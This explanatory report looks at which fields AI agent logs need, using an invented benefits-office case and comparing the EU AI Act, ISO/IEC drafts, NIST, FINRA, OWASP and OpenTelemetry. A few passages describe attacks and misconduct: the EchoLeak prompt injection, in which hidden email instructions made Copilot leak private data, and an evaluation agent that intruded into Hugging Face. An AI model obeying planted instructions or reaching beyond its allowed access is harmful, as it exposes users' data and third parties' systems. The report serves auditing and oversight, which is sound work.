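# Minimum fields for AI agent logs: timestamps, user roles, prompts, responses, sources and versions

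## What an agent log records and who relies on it

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model carries out a task over several steps, using tools that act on the world. It might search documents, look up an account and then send an email or issue a refund. An agent log stores this activity as a series of log records, each describing one event in named fields, such as the time or the name of the model. People use agents so that they don't have to watch every step. Investigators therefore depend on the log when an agent causes harm or makes a decision that someone disputes.

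Proposals for a minimum log often include six fields: timestamp, user role, prompt, response, source attribution and version identifier. Whether those fields are enough to explain a failure depends on how the agent works and who wants the explanation.

### How a run proceeds

This report uses one invented example throughout. A caseworker at a benefits office types a request to an agent: "What is the appeal deadline in this case? Write to the claimant with the date." The agent sends a letter giving 28 April as the last day to appeal. The correct date is 14 April. The claimant posts an appeal on 20 April, and the office rejects it as late.

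The steps between the request and the letter make up a run, which is everything an agent does from receiving a task to ending it. A model on its own only generates text. It becomes an agent when combined with a harness, the software that passes text to the model, carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results.

The run begins when the caseworker's message reaches the harness. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text and data the model receives at one step. The message is a small part of the context, which also includes the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer or the organisation using the agent), descriptions of the available tools and perhaps notes saved from earlier sessions. The harness then sends the context to the model, which in many deployments runs on the servers of another company, the model provider.

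The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for software to carry out an action. In the benefits office, the first output is a tool call to search the policy manual. The harness runs the search, adds the passages it finds to the context, which is called retrieval, and sends the longer context back to the model. The second output is a tool call to get the date of the original decision from the case file. The third is a tool call to post a letter through the letter system. The fourth is a short message to the caseworker: "The deadline is 28 April. I have written to the claimant." If each model call and each tool call counts as one step, the task took seven steps.

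Commercial agents work the same way. Anthropic says its coding agent, Claude Code, evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives the results and repeats until the task is complete. According to GitHub's *The agent loop*, each turn of the loop is exactly one model call, and the model receives the full history every time, including all earlier tool results. InfoQ (2026) notes that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also adds reasoning outputs to the prompt along with the tool calls. Runs can be far longer than seven steps. OpenAI warns that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and exhaust the context window, the most text a model can handle in one call, so the agent's software has to manage what goes into it. If that software drops or shortens older material, nobody can work out what the model received at step 200 by adding up steps 1 to 199.

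### Who can write a log record, and when

Every stage of the cycle can be logged, but no single party is present at all of them. In the table, the deployer is the organisation that uses the agent under its own authority, here the benefits office.

| Stage | What a log record can hold | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| The task arrives | The typed request, the time, the account or role behind it | The deployer |
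| The harness assembles the context | System prompt, saved notes, tool descriptions, retrieved documents | Whoever runs the harness, often the deployer |
| The model responds | The input as it arrived, the output, the time, the session, the account | The model provider; the harness can keep a copy |
| A tool acts | The parameters, the reply, any error, the change in the tool's own system | The harness for what it sent and received; the tool's owner for what changed |
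| The result returns to the context | The text that the harness actually passed on, after any shortening | Whoever runs the harness |
| The run ends | The final answer and whether the run finished or failed | The deployer |

The harness is the best place to log an agent's activity. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) built a research tool on an open-source harness that lets a logger intervene before a turn begins, before each model call, and once the request is assembled. The log holds the complete context at each model call, the exact request sent to the model provider, every tool definition and tool call, each saved memory that entered the context, and changes to files. It also holds both the model name requested and the model name reported back.

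That much detail can matter because a saved user preference can change which sources a model cites. Hagar ran 3,000 trials in which six models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections from fixed search results. A saved note that the user preferred a certain publisher raised that publisher's presence among the first three cited sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. Someone with only the question, the search results and the answer could not have seen why. Hagar controlled the harness, but a deployer that buys a finished product may see much less of the product's harness.

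The model provider sees less. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a company hosting a model keeps the input, output, time, session and account for each call. It does not see the agent's tools, its environment or its effects on the outside world. The deployer controls those. The person affected by the agent's actions sees only the effects. The paper cites the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, by an agent from an OpenAI evaluation. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and began to reconstruct it, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalous activity in its evaluation. The attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI, and the attribution came only when the two investigations met.

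Tool owners hold records that an agent's log may lack. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) define an agent's activity log as all the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters and parsing code, but they find that even this log would leave gaps. For example, if an agent works through a browser, snapshots of the screen may not show whether someone accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. In the benefits office, the harness can record that it requested a letter, but only the letter system can show that the letter was sent.

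*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes developers responsible for building the logging, deployers for configuring and protecting it, and whoever coordinates several agents for keeping the records coherent across them. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), EU law requires both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system to retain the logs they control. The provider is the party that develops the system, or has it developed, and places it on the market.

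### Debugging trace, security audit log, business record

People use "log" for all three of these, which causes much of the confusion about minimum fields. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a draft for the US standards institute NIST, defines a log broadly as a record of events within an organisation's computing assets, made up of entries that each concern one event. The three differ in why someone keeps the entries and who will read them.

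Engineers use debugging traces to find faults. OpenTelemetry, a project that publishes common formats for monitoring software, defines a trace in its *Observability primer* as the path of a single request through a system. A trace consists of spans, each covering one unit of work with its name, times and other metadata (fields that describe an event without its content). For an agent, a span corresponds roughly to a step and a trace to a run. A plain log line isn't necessarily tied to a particular request, so an engineer who reads "10:42 letter sent" may not know which request caused it.

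Traces vary widely in how much they contain. The evaluation framework *AgentAudit* (2026) records the user's original request and, separately, the effective prompt that reached the model, along with tool arguments, tool replies, changes in the environment and the final response. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft set of common field names for agents, includes much less by default. System instructions and messages to and from the model are all opt-in, partly because they are likely to contain personal data. A team that follows the draft without opting in may therefore have a trace of model names, token counts and durations, but not what the caseworker asked or what the model answered. The conventions also allow for sampling, where software keeps only some of its traces. A sample may be enough for an engineer studying slow responses, but a claimant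 whose run was not sampled has no trace to rely on.

A security audit log is used to check whether an action was permitted and to help detect intrusion and misuse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists what it should record for a tool call: the instruction behind the call, the permissions in force at the time, the tool's inputs and outputs, and the outcome of any policy check. Sensitive inputs are redacted, which suits an analyst looking for abuse but may hinder an engineer who needs the exact value to trace a fault. The log must also resist tampering, because an attacker who takes over an agent could otherwise erase the evidence.

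The international standard ISO 15489, as quoted by the Digital Preservation Coalition, defines a record as information that an organisation or person keeps "as evidence and as an asset" in meeting legal obligations or doing business. A trusted record has four qualities: it is what it purports to be, its contents are accurate, it is complete and unaltered, and people can find it. A debugging trace that engineers delete after a month might be impossible to find by the time someone complains.

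The same file can move from one category to another. The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, which accompanied a *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers* (2026) dated 21 August, explains when AI prompts, outputs and audit trails become federal records. An audit trail of what employees do with an AI system does not become a federal record merely because the agency retains it, but it does if the agency captures it and uses it in an investigation. The agency may then destroy it only under an approved schedule. If the benefits office were a US federal agency, its agent's trace could sit for weeks as technical data and become a federal record on the day someone pulled it to look into the claimant's complaint, when it would be too late to add a missing field.

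### Five readers and their questions

An engineer wants to know which step of a run went wrong and whether it will go wrong again under the same conditions, which requires the complete input to the model. Ezell and colleagues say that reconstructing an incident also requires the exact model and system version, and runtime settings such as the random seed.

The security analyst asks whether a person or a piece of text got the agent to do something it should not have done. In EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers reported in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an email with hidden instructions could lead the underlying model to reveal private information without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues note that public advisories described what happened but left out the details that would explain why the agent followed the instructions. They argue that investigators would need the email as the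 agent ingested it, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the outputs to diagnose it properly. A document in the claimant's case file could carry planted text in the same way.

A regulator cares more about how many letters were wrong than about any single letter. It wants to know whether the office kept the logs it had to keep, and whether the same system gave other claimants a wrong date. Finding those other claimants means comparing runs, which is hard if log records name the system vaguely or inconsistently.

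Before a court can decide who is responsible for the missed deadline, it has to decide whether it can rely on the log. Because the office wrote the log and has an interest in the outcome, the court will want to know who could have altered an entry, and whether the entry was written at the time of the event or in the week the complaint came in.

The claimant never saw the agent and may not know that one was involved. They want to know who made the decision, on what basis, and how to get it put right. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) suggests that an affected person may need only the action that concerned them, the authority claimed for it, the responsible organisation and a route to correction. To use that route, the person also needs an identifier for the action, such as a reference number on the letter.

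Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems. Monitoring or traces were clearly visible in 37 of them, but a way for people to challenge an action was clearly visible in only one. One person classified the documents, the sample was hand-picked, and a deployed system may have complaint procedures that no paper mentions. The imbalance still fits the history of these tools, which engineers built for engineers. Shi and DiFranzo doubt that one trace can serve everybody, because a full trace exposes private data and a summary may omit the evidence that a complainant needs. They prefer to give each reader a separate view linked to the same action identifier and underlying record.

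### The thin record

Suppose that the benefits office kept one log record for the whole run, with all six fields filled in.

| Field | What it means | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | The date and time of a stated event, by a stated clock | 16 March 2026, 10:42 |
| User role | The function and permissions under which a person made the request | Caseworker |
| Prompt | The input to the model, of which the user's message is only a part | "What is the appeal deadline in this case? Write to the claimant with the date." |
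| Response | What the model returned at a step, whether text for a person or a tool call | "The deadline is 28 April. I have written to the claimant." |
| Source attribution | A record of which documents, data or parties the material behind a response came from | Policy manual |
| Version identifier | A label that picks out one exact state of a model, prompt, tool or document | Larch (an invented model family) |

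A checklist would pass it. An investigator would still have to ask:

- Does 10:42 mark the caseworker's request, the posting of the letter or the moment the system saved the entry?
- Which caseworker made the request, and did that person have authority over this case?
- What else did the model read before it answered, and did that include the right decision date?
- What text did the letter contain, and did the letter system accept it on the first attempt or the third?
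- Which edition of the manual did the agent search, and which passage did it find?
- Which release of Larch was running that morning, with which system prompt?
- Which entries in the case system and the letter system belong to this run?

The last question arises because the record has no linking identifier, a code shared by records from the same run. Without one, the office can only match entries by time, and several caseworkers may have been sending letters at 10:42 on a Monday.

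At least three explanations fit this record equally well. The search may have returned an out-of-date edition of the manual, which whoever maintains the document store would need to fix. The case file may have held the wrong decision date, in which case a clerk made the error weeks before the agent ran. The model may also have had the right rule and date but miscounted the days.

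## What "minimum" means in laws, standards and guidance

A logging rule can set a minimum for which events must be recorded, which fields each record must contain, and how long an organisation must keep the records. The six fields concern only the contents of a record, so an organisation can fill in all six and still keep too few records or delete them too early.

The benefits office could go wrong in any of these ways. If it logs only the final message to the caseworker, that record can be complete, but there is no record of the letter. If it logs all seven steps but not which edition of the manual the agent searched, every event is recorded but a necessary field is missing. If it logs everything but deletes its logs after 30 days, the record of 16 March is deleted on 15 April, five days before the claimant posts the appeal.

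The EU AI Act, often cited as the source of a minimum log, sets a minimum for which events to log and how long to keep the logs, but for almost all systems it does not specify which fields to record.

### Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) of the EU AI Act

The Act's logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These are either AI built into certain regulated products or stand-alone systems in sensitive fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires such a system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The logging must cover events relevant to three purposes:

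- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or may have undergone a substantial modification;
- helping the provider to monitor the system once it is on the market;
- helping the deployer to monitor the system in operation.

The general duty goes no further. It contains no list of fields, not even a timestamp.

A provider therefore has to work out the fields from the purposes. To identify a substantial modification, it has to tell one version of the system from another, so the log probably needs a version identifier. It also has to see at least some of the letters to notice that they carry wrong dates. Whether monitoring requires the full text of every prompt is much less clear, and careful providers could disagree.

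The looseness is reasonable because the same article has to cover exam-marking software, credit scoring and face recognition, and many of those systems have nothing that an engineer would call a prompt. But it can leave people like the claimant without an explanation. None of the three purposes is to explain a single decision to the person it affected, so a log could serve all three and still leave nobody able to say why the letter gave 28 April.

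The Act lists fields for only one group of systems: those for remote biometric identification, which identify people at a distance, typically by comparing faces with a database. Under Article 12(3) their logs must record at least:

- the start and end date and time of each use;
- the reference database against which the system checked the input;
- the input data for which the search led to a match;
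- the identity of the people who verified the result.

Even this list differs a good deal from the six fields. It includes times and the reference database, which is a kind of source attribution, but no version identifier. The last item covers only the people who check a match before anyone acts on it, so an officer who starts a search but does not verify the result need not appear. Article 12(3) requires the input data only after a match, so the log need not keep the image of someone the system wrongly failed to recognise.

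Separate articles cover retention. Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change the period. Six months is only the minimum, so an organisation that deletes every log at that point has not necessarily complied. If the benefits office did so, it would delete the record of 16 March in mid-September, which may be too soon for a slow complaint.

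These articles may not cover the benefits office's agent. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. An agent that looks up an appeal deadline and posts a letter arguably does none of these, even though a mistake could make the claimant lose the right to appeal.

### A deferral to December 2027 and August 2028

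None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them (Official Journal of the European Union, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The regulation is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July.

*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the postponed dates in the new Article 113 as 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in regulated products. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, so it delays Articles 12, 19 and 26 together. The official timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, also shows the amended Act taking full effect in 2028.

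EU legislators gave missing standards as one reason. According to a recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), delays in preparing standards and in setting up national authorities made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". In other words, companies would have had to comply with Article 12 before there was agreement on what compliance involved.

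Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, points out that the delay lets some people demand an explanation from an organisation that had no duty under Article 12 to record what happened. Article 86 of the Act has given some people affected by a high-risk system's decision a right to an explanation since 2 August 2026, but the logging that could support one does not become compulsory until December 2027, sixteen months later. Mahale adds that nobody has established what an agent's records must contain for someone to work out afterwards which step caused the outcome.

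### ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1

A more exact list is most likely to appear in standards, which are voluntary, though some carry legal weight. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write "harmonised" standards to support EU laws. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each AI Act standard after publication and, if the standard reflects the law accurately, submits its reference to the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities presume that a provider following the standard has met the matching legal requirements (a "presumption of conformity").

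Two logging standards are forthcoming. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, as the technical specification. The draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and maps its requirements to the AI Act.

#### What the international draft requires

In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, which CEN-CENELEC circulated as *Artificial intelligence*, mostly uses "can" when it describes a log entry. An entry can include a timestamp, a label for the component or person that generated it, an event code, the data itself and a severity level.

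In the clause on traceability, even the timestamp is only a recommendation. Log entries about events "should be timestamped", but any timestamp must be accurate enough for the type of event. The provider's technical documentation must justify the precision of timestamps "where used", which implies that some logs might not use them.

A later clause covers what to log. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from a German engineering and certification organisation, lists what logs must capture: error details, the steps taken to handle an error, and other context such as timestamps, component identifiers and user IDs "where privacy permits". The summary may overstate how much is compulsory, because the clause has separate parts for required and recommended information.

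The mandatory requirements concern the method of logging. A provider must choose which events to log according to risk. It must log inputs or outputs relevant to detecting an event as often as is feasible and necessary to manage the risk. It must also make it possible to trace connections between events and log entries, where risk management requires this and the technology allows it. This last requirement in effect calls for a linking identifier, which is not one of the six fields.

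In the benefits office, the draft's triggers for logging include the caseworker's request and its outcome. Other triggers include software errors, possible attacks, changes in model performance and human interventions. The steps between request and outcome may not be logged, because the draft lists exchanges between a system and its components, and the use of stored or external data, only as information that a log can include. Whether the manual search is recorded depends on whether the provider's risk assessment identified a wrong search result as a danger.

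The provider's documentation must explain the criteria for deciding which events matter, justify any limits set for privacy or storage, specify the structure of the log data, and state what happens if the log's memory overflows. An auditor can then criticise the provider's reasoning even without a fixed list. A general standard may not be able to do more, since, according to the draft's introduction, developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running".

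#### What the European draft adds

The May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, incorporates requirements from ISO/IEC 24970 by reference and groups events under the Act's purposes. For Article 12, it defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct a sufficient account of how the system was functioning from the automatic logs. The account is sufficient if an authority or provider can verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

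Under this definition, a version identifier is hard to leave out, because nobody can check a system against the marketed version without knowing which version ran. But the definition is a test for regulators and providers, and an agent could pass it by matching its marketed version exactly and staying within its purpose, yet still miscount the days to an appeal deadline.

Two other details in the draft would help an investigator. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not happen, so the letter system's failure to confirm a letter would count. And if a hazardous situation could lead to irreversible harm, the provider has to make sure that logs last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which could be far longer than six months.

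The draft has a separate clause on fields for remote biometric identification, with headings that follow the four items in Article 12(3). For other systems, it starts with the events to be logged, as the Act does.

#### Neither is ready to rely on in Europe

CEN and CENELEC put prEN 18229-1 out to public enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment, on 28 May 2026. Its catalogue entry gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before Article 12 begins to apply. The Commission has to complete its review in those six months. So far, only one AI Act standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has completed the whole process. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced its listing on 19 October 2026.

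CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that lets the two bodies skip the final formal vote on draft AI standards when the enquiry goes well. They then address comments from the enquiry in the next version. If they do this for the logging standard, a missing field that someone points out now could still be missing from the first edition.

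The international text is further along, though its exact status is unclear. ISO members voted on a draft between November 2025 and February 2026, and Smith reported in June that it had reached the final draft stage. DIN, the German standards body, calls it ISO/IEC 24970:2026 on its *Artificial intelligence* project page, the form ISO uses for finished editions. The same page still marks the European version as a final draft and sells only the 2025 draft. A standards repository also lists ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* as a final draft. ISO may have published the standard by now, but a European provider can't yet use either text to claim a presumption of conformity.

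### Guidance and conventions outside EU law

FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, comes closer to naming the usual fields. *GenAI*, a topic FINRA added to its guidance for 2026, recommends ongoing monitoring of prompts, responses and outputs. That monitoring "may include" storing prompt and output logs, tracking which model version the firm used and when, and having people review the outputs.

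The whole list appears under things that firms "may want to consider", so a firm that stores no prompts has not broken a rule by ignoring the list. It might still break one of FINRA's existing rules on supervision, communications or recordkeeping, which apply whatever technology a firm uses. For agents, the guidance warns that multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace and suggests that firms consider how to track an agent's actions and decisions, but it names no fields to log.

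By contrast, NIST has had a compulsory field list for years. Its catalogue of security controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), also known as SP 800-53, applies to US federal information systems, and many other organisations adopt it voluntarily. Control AU-3 requires an audit record to establish:

- what type of event occurred;
- when it occurred;
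- where it occurred;
- the source of the event;
- its outcome;
- the identity of any people or things associated with it.

This list also has six items, but only the time clearly matches one of the six fields for agents. A record of the letter could satisfy AU-3 by showing that the agent's account asked the letter system to post a letter at 10:42, on behalf of a named caseworker, and that the request succeeded. The record would not need to include any of the letter's text. AU-3 suits its original purpose of showing who did what to a computer system, but it was not meant to explain why a model chose a date.

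NIST also separates the three minimums more clearly than most. AU-3 covers only the contents of a record. Two other controls have the organisation specify which events to log (AU-2) and set the retention period (AU-11).

The AI Security Verification Standard is a voluntary checklist from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. A 2025 draft called for developers to log all user prompts and model responses with appropriate metadata, such as the timestamp, user ID, session ID and model version. Of the texts here, that requirement comes closest to the six fields, but it lists a user ID instead of a role and leaves out source attribution. It also adds a session ID, which is useful because it can serve as a linking identifier. OWASP continued to revise the standard's wording after that draft.

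OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI name fields but don't require all of them to be filled in, and the names are still changing. *Gen AI*, the old catalogue page, now marks each current field as moved to a separate repository and lists the former fields for a prompt and a completion as removed. Separate fields for the chat history, the system instructions and the model's output messages now hold that content, which remains opt-in. Software that looks for a field called "prompt" may therefore find nothing, even in a trace that holds the whole conversation.

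The conventions go beyond the six fields in some respects, adding a conversation identifier, the arguments and results of tool calls, the search text and the identifiers of retrieved documents. However, they have no field for a person's function in an organisation. In recorded messages, "role" means whether the message came from the user, the model or a tool, so a log can label every message with a role without recording whether the user was a caseworker or an administrator.

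### The six fields compared

The marks below show how each text is worded, not whether it is binding. FINRA's list is guidance, for example, and OWASP's requirements apply only to those who choose to follow them. The table omits prEN 18229-1 because that draft is organised around events.

| Text | Timestamp | User role | Prompt | Response | Source attribution | Version identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
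| AI Act, Article 12(1)–(2), all high-risk systems | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| AI Act, Article 12(3), remote biometric identification | Required: start and end of each use | Absent; identity of verifiers instead | Required only for input that led to a match | Absent | Required: the reference database | Absent |
| ISO/IEC 24970, 2025 draft | Recommended | Absent from VDE's summary, which has user IDs | Required if relevant to detecting an event | Required if relevant to detecting an event | Optional | Absent from VDE's summary, which has component identifiers |
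| FINRA, 2026 | Optional: when the firm used each model version | Absent | Optional | Optional | Absent | Optional |
| NIST SP 800-53, AU-3 | Required | Absent; identity instead | Absent | Absent; outcome of the event instead | Absent | Absent |
| OWASP, 2025 draft | Recommended, as an example of metadata | Absent; user ID instead | Required | Required | Absent | Recommended, as an example of metadata |
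| OpenTelemetry, generative AI conventions | Required: part of every span | Absent | Optional | Optional | Optional: identifiers of retrieved documents | Recommended: model name |

No text in the table contains all six fields, and no other official guidance seems to list them together. They are best treated as a common core drawn from overlapping texts, so adopting all six is an organisation's own choice.

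User role fits that description least well, because none of these texts requires it. Where they deal with people, they call for an identity or a user ID. The role looks like a substitute that someone might choose to keep names out of storage. An organisation that records the role instead should check whether another rule requires it to name the person.

The word "source" has different meanings in different lists, which makes the lists hard to match. In AU-3, the source of an event is where it came from, such as an account or a machine. In the ISO/IEC draft, a source identifier shows which component or person generated the log entry. Neither meaning is the same as source attribution in the six fields. The benefits office could enter "letter system" in a "source" field and satisfy a reviewer who had either meaning in mind, without recording the edition of the policy manual.

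### Longer lists presented as mandatory

Some compliance tools are much more specific than the law. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads a company's answers to a compliance questionnaire and flags gaps under the AI Act. One of its logging checks flags missing "mandatory fields": an AI system ID, a timestamp, an input reference, the output, an operator ID and risk flags. Another flags logs that are not linked to version information.

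These are sensible things to record, but Article 12 does not list them. Driouich and colleagues derived their categories from engineering research as well as from the Act, and the word "mandatory" obscures which came from which. A company might therefore fail the check with a lawful log, or pass it with an inadequate one if the events it logs don't serve the purposes in Article 12.

In a test on 41 questionnaire items from nine AI systems, the tool achieved an F1 score of 0.831 (1 is perfect) at identifying the exact type of gap, against 0.533 for the best alternative. But two experts had labelled the correct answers using the tool's own definitions, so the score measures how well the tool applies those definitions, not whether they match the law.

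The tool got a perfect score on retention, where it compares a company's stated period with the six-month minimum in Article 19. This minimum is the Act's only numerical logging rule, and checking it covers only half of the duty, because the period must also be appropriate for the system. A company that keeps logs for seven months passes, even if the appropriate period is two years.

Other lists are explicitly proposals. *Agentic process evidence*, from the software company JFrog, marks each field as mandatory or optional within its own format, which is meant mainly for agents that write code. A session log must have a session identifier, the name and version of the harness, and a series of timestamped events. The model and the list of documents the agent used are optional. The signed statement that accompanies the finished work must name an accountable owner by login or email address.

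These choices make sense for a company that wants to know which agent session produced a piece of software and who is responsible for it. They would work badly for the benefits office, which could follow the format exactly, name the caseworker as owner, and still have no record of which release of Larch wrote to the claimant or which edition of the manual it had read.

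## Timestamps: time, order and proof against later changes

A proper timestamp needs to identify the event it records and the clock that supplied the time. The timestamp in the benefits office's single record, 16 March 2026, 10:42, identifies neither.

It is easy to infer too much from even a good timestamp, which records when an event happened but doesn't by itself establish its duration, order or cause. Measuring duration takes two readings, one at the start of the event and one at the end, preferably from the same clock. Timestamps from two machines show which event came first only if their clocks agree more closely than the gap between the events. Cause is even harder to establish. The agent looked up the decision date before it requested the letter, but that doesn't show that the wrong deadline came from the case file.

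### Five times an investigator needs

| Event | What its time helps to establish | Who can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Which manual edition and case data were current when the caseworker asked | The office |
| Model call | Which release of Larch was in service, and which of the model provider's records matches the call | The harness and the model provider |
| Tool execution | Whether the agent requested the letter after the search had returned, and whether it tried more than once | The harness and the tool's owner |
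| Human approval | Whether anyone approved the letter before it went out, and how long they had it on screen | The system that grants approvals |
| Delivery | When the claimant received the letter and could begin to rely on it | The letter system or the postal carrier |

The office's agent posts letters without approval, but many organisations would want a person to check first. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm whose policy requires a person to approve certain emails before its agent sends them. For one email, the authorisation server logged the approval at 10:02:11, the agent's log has an entry at 10:02:14, and the mail gateway logged delivery at 10:02:15. Separate systems wrote the three records, so an auditor can check that the approval came first without relying on the agent's log alone.

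For a second email, the agent's log shows only that someone clicked to confirm in the chat window. The authorisation server has no matching approval, and the firm's policy doesn't count the click as one, so recording the exact time of the click would not show that the email was approved.

### UTC, precision and clock error

A local time such as 10:42 is ambiguous unless the reader knows the time zone. It can be ambiguous even then, because a time such as 01:30 occurs twice on the night clocks go back an hour in autumn. Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the reference from which countries set their local times, avoids both problems.

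*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format in which every timestamp must state its offset from UTC. It recommends using UTC itself, marked with a final Z, and recording milliseconds. The letter request might then have the timestamp 2026-03-16T10:42:04.120Z.

The proposal is a useful worked example but not an adopted standard. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF's page for the first version, from March 2026, lists Sharif's draft as an individual submission with no intended status. The second version, from August, expires in February 2027. Its legal claims also need checking, because it describes ISO/IEC 24970, the logging standard, as a standard for AI life cycle processes and still gives August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's logging duties, although EU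 legislators had postponed them in July.

A timestamp recorded to the millisecond can still be wrong by two seconds if the machine's clock is slow. Computer clocks drift, so machines regularly compare their time with a reference server and correct it, usually through the Network Time Protocol. Sharif's draft requires this synchronisation and an alert when the drift exceeds 100 milliseconds. It also requires the first record of a session to name the clock source, where available, which helps an investigator judge how far to trust the times. If the agent controls its own clock, the draft suggests comparing its timestamps with those from the tools it called.

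### Start, end and time of writing

Many events last long enough for a single timestamp to be misleading. Suppose the letter system takes 40 seconds to process a request and the caseworker presses "cancel" after 20. If the record has only one time for the letter, an investigator can't tell whether the cancellation came before, during or after processing. Separate start and end fields would show that it came during processing. The AI Act requires both times in its rule on biometric identification, but only for each use of the system, not for individual events within that use.

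Sharif's own sample log shows how easily start and end times get mixed up. One record gives a payment's time as 14:00:00.320 and its duration as 890 milliseconds. The time must be the start of the payment, because adding the duration gives 14:00:01.210, exactly when the session closes. But the record's label indicates that the software wrote it after the payment finished, so a reader might take the time as the end. Another record, labelled as written before a sanctions check, already contains the check's duration of 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known in advance. Readers can sort out these problems only because the sample includes durations, which the draft makes optional.

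The "record_phase" label, which shows whether the software wrote a record before, during or after the action, is still a good idea. For any action that changes something outside the agent, such as sending a message, the draft requires high-risk systems to write one record beforehand with the authorisation decision and another afterwards with the outcome. A record written only afterwards can't prove that any check came first. The earlier record is also useful after a crash, because it shows that the agent was about to send a message even if nothing recorded the result.

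### Two clocks 300 milliseconds apart

Suppose the benefits office later splits the task between two sub-agents, which are agents that do parts of a task for another agent. A research sub-agent works out the deadline and passes it to a letter sub-agent on another machine, whose clock is 300 milliseconds slow.

| Event | Actual time | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|
| Research sub-agent works out "28 April" | 10:42:07.000 | 10:42:07.000 |
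| Research sub-agent sends the date | 10:42:07.020 | 10:42:07.020 |
| Letter sub-agent receives the date | 10:42:07.060 | 10:42:06.760 |
| Letter sub-agent requests the letter | 10:42:07.110 | 10:42:06.810 |

When the log entries are sorted by recorded time, the letter request appears 190 milliseconds before the deadline calculation. An investigator could easily conclude that the letter sub-agent made up the date and spend a week examining the wrong component.

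Better synchronisation makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Two clocks that are each within 100 milliseconds of the correct time can differ from each other by up to 200, and the message between the sub-agents took only 40.

#### Lamport's "happened before"

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, showed how to define order without using physical clocks at all. In this definition, a process is a sequence of events in a known order, such as the steps of one sub-agent. Event *a* "happened before" event *b* if one of these rules applies:

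1. Both events belong to the same process, and *a* comes earlier in it.
2. *a* is the sending of a message, and *b* is the receipt of that message.
3. *a* happened before some other event, which happened before *b*.

In the office's example, rule 1 places the calculation before the sending, and the receipt before the letter request. Rule 2 places the sending before the receipt. Rule 3 therefore places the calculation before the letter request, whatever the clocks showed.

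Lamport calls two events concurrent if neither happened before the other. For example, a third sub-agent might have updated the case notes at about the same time without exchanging messages with the other two. The rules then give no order between that update and the letter. "Happened before" is therefore a partial order, meaning that it ranks only some pairs of events.

The relation also shows which events could have caused others. According to Lamport, saying that *a* happened before *b* means that *a* could have affected *b*. If the log includes every message, an investigator can rule out the case-notes update as a cause of the wrong letter. The calculation remains a possible cause, but the investigator would need the content of the messages to prove that it was the actual one.

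#### The fields that restore the order

These rules require three kinds of field in the log. A sequence number gives the order of records within one sub-agent. A parent-step reference identifies the step that led to the current one, so the letter sub-agent's first record can point to the message that supplied the date. A linking identifier is shared by all records of the run.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, applies this across organisations. The user's software, the agent and any outside service each write their own records, and every request carries a shared trace identifier. If the letter system copied the identifier into its records, the office could find the right letter without guessing from the time.

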